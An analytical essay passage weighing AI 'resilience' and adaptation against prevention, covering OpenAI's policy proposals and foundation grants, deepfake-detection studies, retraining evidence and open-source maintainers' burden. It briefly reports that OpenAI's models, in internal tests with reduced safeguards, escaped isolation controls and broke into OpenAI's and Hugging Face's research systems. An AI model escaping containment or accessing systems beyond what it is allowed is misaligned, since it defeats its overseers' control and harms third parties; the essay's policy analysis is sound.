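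This argument is stronger for old capabilities than for new ones. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1bn to train, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim would imply. It would take six years for the cost to fall to $1m. For much of that time, only rich organisations could build such a model, and a government could regulate them. Controls on developers could therefore give everyone else time to adapt, unless somebody steals or publishes the model first. This fits the view of Bernardi and colleagues, who describe adaptation as a complement to such controls. They also accept that rules aimed at the most capable models of the day may remain more workable than rules aimed at a fixed level of ability.

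They also give a reason for adaptation that may worry critics. Restricting what a model knows about viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists. If society can protect itself in other ways, it can allow more use by students and scientists and more open release of models. They openly treat adaptation as a partial substitute for restriction. This is reasonable if the protection works, as it did for the town with good flood barriers, but not if people only believe that it works.

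Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, and they describe adaptation as a three-step cycle that a society can get better at carrying out. This definition avoids the old complaint that resilience means going back to how things were. But particular people have to carry out the cycle. For extreme cases, one remedy on their list is to rerun an election after AI-generated media has misled voters. Officials would have to organise it, taxpayers would pay, and voters would have to turn out twice. The framework divides the harm into stages, but this leaves open whether the company whose model made the fakes should contribute. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework to help people think of possible measures and don't claim that any of them is worth adopting, so this is more a gap for others to fill than a fault.

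### Scoring a country's readiness

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure the capacity that Bernardi and colleagues want to build. They argue that testing a model can't by itself show how dangerous it will be, because the damage also depends on where people use it. One of the four authors was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two contributed while working at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub.

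The indicators fall into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poverty, weak public services or heavy reliance on digital systems. *Coping capacity* covers what a country can do straight after a shock, and might include its stocks of medicines and teams for handling cyber attacks. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term policies, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

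A trial using public data on Australia found that the country might benefit from better stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and better cybersecurity in government. It was difficult to tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined "enough" and many of the sources only ranked countries against each other. A country can rise in such a ranking without improving if the countries above it get worse.

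Gandhi and colleagues say that the framework is "not fully neutral", and some of their choices bear on the critics' claims. They chose to assess whole countries, although they say others could apply the framework to regions, cities or sectors. National figures can hide who is exposed. Two countries might have the same share of computers with up-to-date software, but the outdated machines might be spread evenly across one country and nearly all in rural hospitals in the other.

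Gandhi and colleagues mention that transformation can involve fundamental structural change, but they classify it under adaptive capacity, and several of their examples are AI tools, including systems that predict cyber attacks and detect disease outbreaks. A country could therefore count as transforming itself by buying more AI, without changing who develops it or who is held responsible for the damage. This is stronger support for the claim that resilience preserves the status quo than anything in the framework of Bernardi and colleagues.

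The scores' effect on responsibility would depend on who uses them. A developer that learned a country had almost no medical stockpiles could withhold its model there, help pay for stockpiles, or release the model and treat the shortage as the country's problem. Gandhi and colleagues want developers to consult the scores before releasing a model, which could lead to any of these outcomes. A company that promised in advance to delay a release wherever the scores were too low would be using a measure of resilience for prevention.

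### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more money for AI resilience than it used to give away in total. It granted about $7.6m in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25bn for health and AI resilience together, but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1bn within a year across all its programmes.

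Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, published in June 2026, he named four areas for its first work: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130m in grants. That is about 17 times what it gave in 2024, but about half a per cent of the $25bn. He did not say how the $25bn would be split between resilience and the life sciences.

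So far, the programme does not look much like responsibilization. The foundation pays grant recipients to do the work. Much of the cybersecurity money is meant for organisations that can't afford to defend themselves, which are the most likely to be left with a duty they lack the means to fulfil. The biological work combines prevention, such as making dangerous materials harder to get, with adaptation, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

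Some of what Zaremba says also counts against the accusation that the foundation is replacing prevention with adaptation. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He now thinks alignment is only part of the problem, but adds that it "remains critical". One of his four areas is about the models themselves, and he wants independent institutions to evaluate them. He also hopes that the research on young people will influence how companies design AI products. His idea of AI resilience is thus wider than the usual one, which excludes changes to AI systems. How much this counts in the foundation's favour depends on how much it spends on model safety, since a programme that spent $60m of its first $130m on this would be very different from one that spent $2m.

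He is vaguer about where the danger comes from. He writes that every so often "a technology arrives that reshapes society", as fire and electricity did. He blames malicious actors for biological threats, and code-writing tools "in the wrong hands" for cyber attacks. He mentions "the models we create" and warns that they could break out, but he doesn't discuss whether a company should ever delay releasing one. This omission is a mild form of normalization, like the British plan's treatment of the overheated flat.

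On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed the June post as its latest news on AI resilience. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published that day, announced $50m for 163 American nonprofits, but the money came from a separate fund for community services, the arts and local journalism. A list of the resilience grants, with amounts, would be better evidence of the programme's priorities than Zaremba's essay.

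### What OpenAI asks governments to require

OpenAI (2026) published its own policy agenda on 3 June, which divides the work between headings. Under "Safety", most of the duties fall on AI developers. OpenAI supports state laws that require developers to report on catastrophic risks and safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers, and that penalize those that neglect their responsibilities. It also wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models.

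Under "AI resilience in a changing world", OpenAI assigns much of the work to others. It says schools should teach AI literacy, workers should get training, and small businesses should get help adopting AI. The section on deepfakes is an exception, because OpenAI supports requiring AI tools to mark the images and recordings they produce. Someone who read only the passages on education and work might conclude that society's task is to adjust to whatever AI companies build, but the passages on safety alone would suggest the opposite.

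OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, combines the two by proposing a national safety framework, a stronger federal centre and a "broader resilience plan across government". OpenAI's later statements focus more on developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. A few months later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

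The proposed limits are prevention at the source, so OpenAI does not present adaptation as the only response. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its preferred measure of progress. Without an enforcer, the limits would be promises between companies.

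### Duties that follow control

In its cybersecurity proposals, OpenAI asks the widest range of groups to act. One of the five pillars of its April 2026 action plan was "Enabling users to protect themselves". In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reported a joint appeal, signed by Microsoft, Google and others, for businesses, governments and infrastructure providers to harden their systems.

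On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint that would turn part of this appeal into law. Governments would require AI developers, model hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also named itself as a source of harm. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and had broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On this point OpenAI was franker than the British government, whose resilience plan did not mention property developers who build on flood plains.

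Tying duties to control is a sensible way to avoid making people answerable for things they can't affect, but it can place duties on parties that didn't create the risk. Under this principle, OpenAI would have to contain its agents, and Hugging Face, the victim, would have to secure its own servers against them. That may be unavoidable, since nobody else can secure those servers, but it leaves open who should pay for the work. The principle can also assign duties to parties that lack the means to carry them out. A town's water utility controls its pumps, but the software that runs them may be twenty years old, and nobody on the staff may know how to replace it.

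The documents give these answers to the questions asked of the disaster plans.

| Document | Who should act | Who pays | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues, 2024 | Society as a whole, including developers, governments and targets | Left open by the framework | AI capabilities and harmful uses of them |
| Gandhi and colleagues, 2025 | Governments and developers who consult the scores | Left open by the scores | AI capabilities combined with national weaknesses |
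| Zaremba, 2026 | Grant recipients | The OpenAI Foundation | Malicious users, and models that escape control |
| OpenAI's agenda, 2026 | Developers on catastrophic risk, many others on education and work | Mostly unstated, but data centres pay for the electricity costs they add | The most advanced models, and misuse |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity blueprint, 2026 | Developers, hosts, deployers and users | Partly whoever controls each system | Attackers, weak security and OpenAI's own models |

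### Whether the neoliberal label fits

OpenAI's agenda fits the part of the critics' definition of neoliberalism about markets better than the part about withdrawing collective provision. Altman and Brockman argue that competition between AI companies gives users more choice and prevents power from becoming concentrated. In the passages on work, OpenAI asks people to learn new skills and use AI more, which recalls the Australian policy that prepared disabled people for work without increasing the number of jobs.

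The same agenda calls for a stronger federal agency and compulsory evaluations, and OpenAI says it will work on portable benefits, public wealth funds and better safety nets. This suggests that the company does not want the state to withdraw. However, the requests for regulation are fairly specific, while the company says only that its work on the economy "contemplates" the benefits and wealth funds.

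The agenda also supports a federal law that would override state laws on the same frontier risks. It doesn't make clear whether that law would be stricter or weaker than California's, so readers can't tell whether developers in California would face more regulation or less. As with the disaster plans, the document shows what OpenAI is willing to request in public. To find out what OpenAI works hardest for, a researcher would need lobbying records and would have to compare the bills it supported with the amendments it sought.

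### When the developer pays for the defences

A critic could object that OpenAI's foundation is paying people to adapt to OpenAI's products. The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at $130bn when it restructured in October 2025. If a grant recipient's findings led to a delay that took 1% off that value, the foundation would lose $1.3bn, ten times its first round of resilience grants. This is a good reason for outsiders to want safeguards, though it doesn't show that the foundation has chosen grants to protect its stake.

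The obvious reply is that the polluter should pay. The households in the flooded valley complained that the estate's developer paid nothing, and they would have been foolish to refuse its money for drains. If AI companies don't pay for defences against AI, taxpayers or the people at risk will have to. OpenAI already accepts the principle for electricity, since it supports charging data centres for the extra costs they create.

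The reply is right that the money should come from developers, but a gift is a poor substitute for a charge. Suppose a company is about to release a model that will do $10m of damage to other people, and a further safety test costing $4m would halve the damage. If the company has to pay for whatever damage occurs, the test saves it $5m, so it will run it. If it has instead promised a fixed $10m to charity, the test costs $4m and saves it nothing. Without the test, both arrangements raise the same amount for the victims, but only the first rewards prevention. A donor also decides how much to give, when and to whom.

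A defender could answer that nobody knows how to set such a charge for AI. Courts would struggle to trace a cyber attack to one model, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid. Grants can fund defences before the damage happens. These are good reasons to have grants as well as a charge, but they don't show that grants can replace one.

The conflict is greater when a company gives away its own product. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1bn in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training and support, for water systems, local governments, community banks and others with little money. OpenAI warned that AI-enabled attacks would soon become much more widespread, which "puts every organization on notice". Because the help is meant for organisations that need it, the warning is less like responsibilization.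 But OpenAI wants the recipients to use up the $1bn within about six months, and the announcement gives no price for access after that. A utility with two security staff might spend those months coming to depend on a tool that it then can't afford. With the same value in cash, it could have hired somebody, replaced an old system or bought a competitor's product.

OpenAI and its foundation have also given money on terms that avoid this problem. The community grants of October 2026 came without restrictions, and recipients could use any company's AI or none. In February, OpenAI gave $7.5m to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the institute would use its usual selection process, without influence from OpenAI. The same arrangement could work for resilience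 grants, although the people running a fund may still be reluctant to annoy a donor they hope will give again.

The foundation also differs from most donors because it controls the company that creates the risk. An ordinary charity worried about a dangerous model could only pay for defences or campaign against the release, whereas the foundation could use its control of OpenAI to seek a delay. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that, under the 2025 restructuring, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, thought the foundation's charitable record depended as much on whether the product served humanity as on how the money was spent. On that view, the foundation should be held accountable for the releases it allows as well as its grants.

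## Whether users, workers and defenders can carry the burden

Assigning duties to whoever has control, as OpenAI's cybersecurity blueprint does, can give duties to people who lack the means to carry them out. There is now fairly good evidence about what ordinary users, workers and the people who repair software can do.

### Disclaimers and responsible use

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that AI companies use warnings and appeals to good behaviour to shift accountability to their customers. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to check important information. Character.ai reminds its users that its companions aren't real people, and Replika warns that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. Sam Altman told American senators that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with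 the tool".

Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some duties. They think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI, and they don't call the disclaimers on companion apps senseless. But they object that companies offer warnings instead of changing the product. Replika, for example, had no effective way to check users' ages when they wrote. They ask why teenagers can freely use an app that is misleading enough to need a warning.

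The need for a warning is weaker evidence than critics suggest, since ladders carry warnings too. But a ladder maker that prints a warning must still make rungs that hold. A disclaimer becomes responsibilization, rather than just information, if the company can later use it to avoid liability for a bad design.

Whether users can do the checking also matters. Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. A user can check one date in a minute, but to check a summary of twenty articles she would have to read all twenty, which would make the summary unnecessary.

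Carrigan, in *Some sociological thoughts on responsible AI*, expects the burden to get harder to carry. To get anything useful from a chatbot, people once had to think clearly about what they wanted. Newer models can infer this from a vague request and suggest what to do next. Meanwhile, employers press staff to produce more. This is a sociologist's reflection without supporting data, but it identifies two pressures that disclaimers don't remove.

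### Telling real from fake

Advice to watch out for AI fakes assumes that people can recognise them. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this with clones of 220 people's voices, made with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. One group of listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a real voice was paired with its clone, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. Another group, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones.

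Results for pictures vary more. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary viewers identified only 31% of artificial faces, when random guessing would have caught half. But *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a far larger study, in which 50,444 people correctly classified 76% of artificial photographs and 74% of authentic ones. Those pictures included full-length figures and groups, which give a viewer more to inspect than a cropped face. The common claim that people do no better than chance is therefore true only of some fakes.

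Newer fakes seem to be harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed short clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 70–75% of the fakes from two comparison collections, but only 53% of those from recent video generators. They called one generator's clips fake 25% of the time, about as often as they wrongly called real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, which probably exaggerates the problem, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, sound and text appear easier to detect.

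Even experienced viewers' rules of thumb may not transfer. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that people recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image and 43% of clips generated from a written description. Shykula and colleagues, however, found that the animated clips were harder to recognise for two of the three generators they tested both ways.

### Whether training and labels help

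Training usually helps a little. After about five minutes of training, ordinary viewers in Gray and colleagues' study caught 51% of artificial faces, though they still couldn't reliably tell them from real ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, with no loss of trust in real images. A smaller experiment, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, found a gain of less than three points over an untrained group, and trained people became worse at recognising real faces.

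Training can help professionals too. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a half-hour session. It raised their accuracy from 72% to about 81%, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes.

An accuracy of 81% isn't much use where fakes are rare. Suppose that ten in every thousand pictures are fake and that a viewer is right 81% of the time about both kinds. She will catch eight of the fakes but also reject 188 genuine pictures. An analyst can pass all 196 to a colleague for a second look, but a family can't treat every fifth call from a relative as fraud.

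Labels are meant to spare people the work of judging whether content is real. The EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether such a warning is enough. Participants watched an invented local official admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. In one experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those told beforehand that it was fake, and −0.29 among those who saw a version in which noise hid the confession. Measured against that last group, the warning removed about three-fifths of the video's influence.

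Many participants who believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on it. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that participants may have treated the video as a clue to the plot because the whole story was fictional. Labels seem worth having, although fraudsters won't add them to their own videos.

People can often protect themselves from fakes without detecting them. Somebody who gets a call that sounds like her mother can hang up and ring her mother's usual number, without judging whether the voice is real. Kamali and colleagues describe a similar case from December 2025, when an AI-generated picture showed a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until it had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Asking people to verify a claim is much more reasonable than asking them to detect a fake, although the railway and its passengers still bore the disruption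 caused by a picture somebody else had posted.

### The literacy duty in European law

From February 2025, the original version of Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that provided or used AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. This was close to the opposite of responsibilization, because it made employers responsible for training their employees.

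In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and member states to encourage such training. If the 2026 amendments kept to that proposal, a firm that trains nobody no longer breaches Article 4. Supporters of the change could reply that small firms had no clear idea what "sufficient" literacy meant, and that the Act separately requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems. But employees can't insist on training that their firm is only encouraged to provide. Neither version covered a pensioner who gets a call from a cloned voice, because she isn't on any firm's staff.

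### Retraining and "human resilience"

Workers receive more demanding advice. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) write that people whose tasks change must learn new ways to contribute, and need psychological resilience to keep their sense of direction while they do. The evidence that such resilience can be taught is modest. The effects of workplace courses are small and fade, and a review of school programmes that Liu and colleagues cite found a gain of 0.17 standard deviations, with very low certainty.

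They want employers to share the burden by giving staff the authority to question an AI system's output and stop using it, within limits set by safeguards. This answers the complaint that people are given responsibility without power, at least for those who still have a job.

Most of the evidence concerns workers who keep their jobs. In one cited study, 5,172 customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. If the number of problems stays the same, 87 agents can do the work of 100. Researchers have learned a good deal about how those 87 adapt, but very little about what happens to the 13 who are no longer needed.

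Evaluations of retraining are a better guide to what happens to the 13, and their results are mixed. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme, pays for courses and extended unemployment benefit for people who lose their jobs to imports. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were still earning less than similar laid-off workers four years later. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison, using the fact that some officials approved applications more readily than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on chance. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more each year than those who had been turned down.

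A large randomised trial of the main federal employment programmes, published in 2017, had less encouraging results. Offering money for training on top of a counsellor's help did not raise earnings within 30 months. But many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time for a course to pay off.

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman and three colleagues used records of 1.6 million periods of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who had received only help in looking for work. Workers from jobs highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25% less than other workers did. Among these exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general courses, which counts against the popular advice to move towards AI.

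The gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Whether retraining works therefore seems to depend heavily on whether employers are hiring, which personal resilience can't change. Retraining also takes months or years, during which somebody has to pay for the course and the worker's rent. Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* puts institutions first in its title, which fits this evidence better than advice to individuals does. Workers can reasonably be expected to attend a course that someone else funds, but not to ensure that it leads to a job.

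### Who repairs the flaws that AI finds

Much of the world's software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide what goes into each project's official version, so they also have to judge every report of a security flaw.

Software maintainers at first complained about junk security reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports early in 2026 because so many were worthless. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says that in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Different people were using the same tools and finding the same flaws.

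By the autumn the main problem was the number of good reports. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), said that quality was now high but that each report took hours or days to assess. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. If each takes four hours, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, which is nearly two full-time jobs.

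AI companies can find flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's figures from earlier in 2026, when the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. Many of the reports may have been recent, so this percentage doesn't measure how well maintainers do their job.

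Maintainers differ from the households in the flooded valley because they or their predecessors wrote the faulty code. But they gave it away, usually under a licence with no warranty, and companies built products on it. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) summarises an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source, yet most users never pay. The Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4m in 2024. The flaws are old, but AI companies have made them easier to find, for criminals as well as researchers. Reporting the flaws is useful, but it leaves unpaid people to fix them.

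Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which AI slop affected large projects most, and their maintainers named burnout as their main concern.

Some companies have begun to take over part of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. For curl, the checking may help more than the fixes in the title, because Stenberg says a repair is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. The American government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July, and industry groups announced at least five other schemes within two months.

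Others have withdrawn or changed their terms. Google stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October, after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. GitHub's programme now requires people to verify what their AI tools find and show that a flaw could do harm. This rule is easy to introduce, and it shifts the work of checking reports back to whoever ran the tool.

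A software patch doesn't protect the organisations using the software until they install it. An application may contain many open-source components, and each needs its own patch and release, in sequence. Most open-source applications also come without a list of their components, so a clinic with one IT employee may not know that it is running the faulty code. An IBM executive quoted by TechRadar expected about 66,000 newly disclosed flaws in 2026, or 180 a day. Few of them will affect the clinic, but it can't easily find out which, whereas the company that sold it the application can.

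### Making developers and suppliers answerable

Maitra and colleagues want compensation for harm, product recalls, better design and new laws. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, propose more specifically that the creator of a fake, the developer of the software used to make it and the platform that spread it should share liability for the victim's loss. Creators are often anonymous, and prosecutors must prove intent to deceive. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with fraudulent content but doesn't make them directly liable to victims.

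Developers can object that voice cloning has good uses, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it, and that they can't know what every customer intends. These are good reasons not to hold them liable for all misuse, but weaker reasons not to hold them liable for leaving out a practical safeguard, such as a check that the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed. A developer can require such checks while it runs the service, but not once it has released a model for anyone to copy.

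European law is shifting some of the burden to businesses, which can usually afford it. The revised Product Liability Directive extends liability for defective products to software, including AI, for products put on sale from 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter to a teenager hurt by a companion app, but not money lost to a scam. It exempts free software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

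Liability does little for displaced workers. Customer-support agents replaced by AI lose their jobs because the product works, so they have no defect to sue over. Public money for retraining and lost income, perhaps raised from the companies that gain, would help them more.

### Tasks that nobody else can do

Supporters of resilience can reply that some of this work can't be transferred. Only the person who answers a scam call can hang up. A maintainer who knows the code has to judge whether a repair will break something else, and nobody can learn a trade for a worker. Compensation may also take years, while a clinic that loses its records needs them back the next day.

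This is true, but the person who performs a task needn't pay for it, or bear the whole loss when it goes wrong. Companies that depend on curl could pay for its maintainers' time. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to a criminal within the country, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Customers still have to take some care, because a bank can refuse to refund someone who was grossly negligent. Banks can also deduct up to £100 from a claim, but they can do neither when a customer's vulnerability left her unable to protect herself.

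## Whether AI resilience accepts dangerous development

Refunding fraud victims and paying software maintainers would spread the costs of AI more fairly, but AI companies could still build whatever they like. A critic might suspect that AI resilience as a whole takes this freedom for granted, and assumes that more powerful models are coming whatever anyone does, so everybody else had better prepare.

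Supporters of resilience have made three arguments that seem to imply accepting dangerous development. These arguments are based on the falling cost of AI, the history of older technologies, and what people learn by using a new technology. Each might show that nobody can slow the development of dangerous capabilities, or only that capabilities spread once somebody has developed them. The second conclusion is much weaker because it leaves open whether the first developer should wait.

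### Falling costs

Bernardi and colleagues, who argued that cheaper AI is harder to restrict, describe adaptation as "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". They hold development fixed to define one kind of measure, though out of context the phrase sounds like the acceptance that critics complain of. A doctor testing a drug similarly tells her patients to keep their diet the same, without believing that they are unable to change it. Bernardi and colleagues also list other kinds of measure, including a company's decision not to build a system with certain harmful capabilities.

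Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes the argument more precise in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain trained models and building in safeguards. Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A *frontier target* is the most powerful model at any given time, which keeps getting more expensive to train. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the American power grid. That ability may be very expensive to achieve at first, but a program that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

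She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner therefore wants governments to use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators rework their security. They could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or delaying its spread.

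Delaying the frontier itself would also give defenders time. Suppose water utilities begin a 30-month project to harden their systems in January 2027 and finish in July 2029. The first model able to break into such systems appears in January 2028, and a year later anyone can run a copy. The utilities are then exposed to any criminal with a copy for six months. If developers delay the first model by a year, copies become available in January 2030, six months after the utilities have finished. Even if other developers cut that delay to six months, copies become available in July 2029, just as the work ends.

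The argument from falling costs is therefore compatible with slowing development. Toner herself says that it does not apply to frontier targets or to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Leicht's version, in *Locked Down*, has a similar limit, since he expects today's frontier risks to reach consumer hardware "absent intervention".

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in two papers for the Knight Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks and argues that drastic interventions would make matters worse. The follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary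 to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

They think such interventions would gain very little time. Inspectors could enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license new models and restrict open ones, which anyone can download, and it would face the same demand for restrictions with the next powerful technology. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

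This is a good argument against trying to lock up models that already exist. It is less helpful in deciding whether companies should build the next one, partly because the followers' speed depends on the leaders'. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, copy techniques that Americans have already proved, and pick up ideas that leak out. The analysis concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If these rough estimates are approximately right, the short gap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends partly on how fast the leaders go.

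Narayanan and Kapoor also see it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Critics of resilience would say this is exactly what is wrong with it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, correctly, that a criminal is more to blame for an attack than the company whose tool he used. But the schools and hospitals they want to protect are less to blame than either, and somebody has to pay for their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust restrictions partly because they burden people who are not responsible for the harm, but resilience does the same if schools and hospitals have to pay.

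They also admit that resilience requires a government to pass laws, fund the work and coordinate many agencies, which the American federal government is not known for doing well. They want it to improve, but until it does, it is unfair to compare a badly enforced restriction with well-funded resilience.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders adapted. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do. Toner doesn't make so strong a claim, but she admits that adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. The faster someone expects AI to progress, the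 more reason they have to seek extra time rather than rely on adaptation.

### Fire and electricity

Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, put the argument from history briefly. "There is no way to align fire," he told the journalist Alex Heath in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026), and he said the same of electricity. Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society has to withstand it.

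Zaremba had just said that even the safest models would not solve the problem of lost jobs. He is right, because a model that does exactly what an employer asks can still put a clerk out of work. But the comparison with fire fails more generally. Unlike fire, models can be trained to refuse requests. Companies do this routinely, and his own programme funds research on making models safer.

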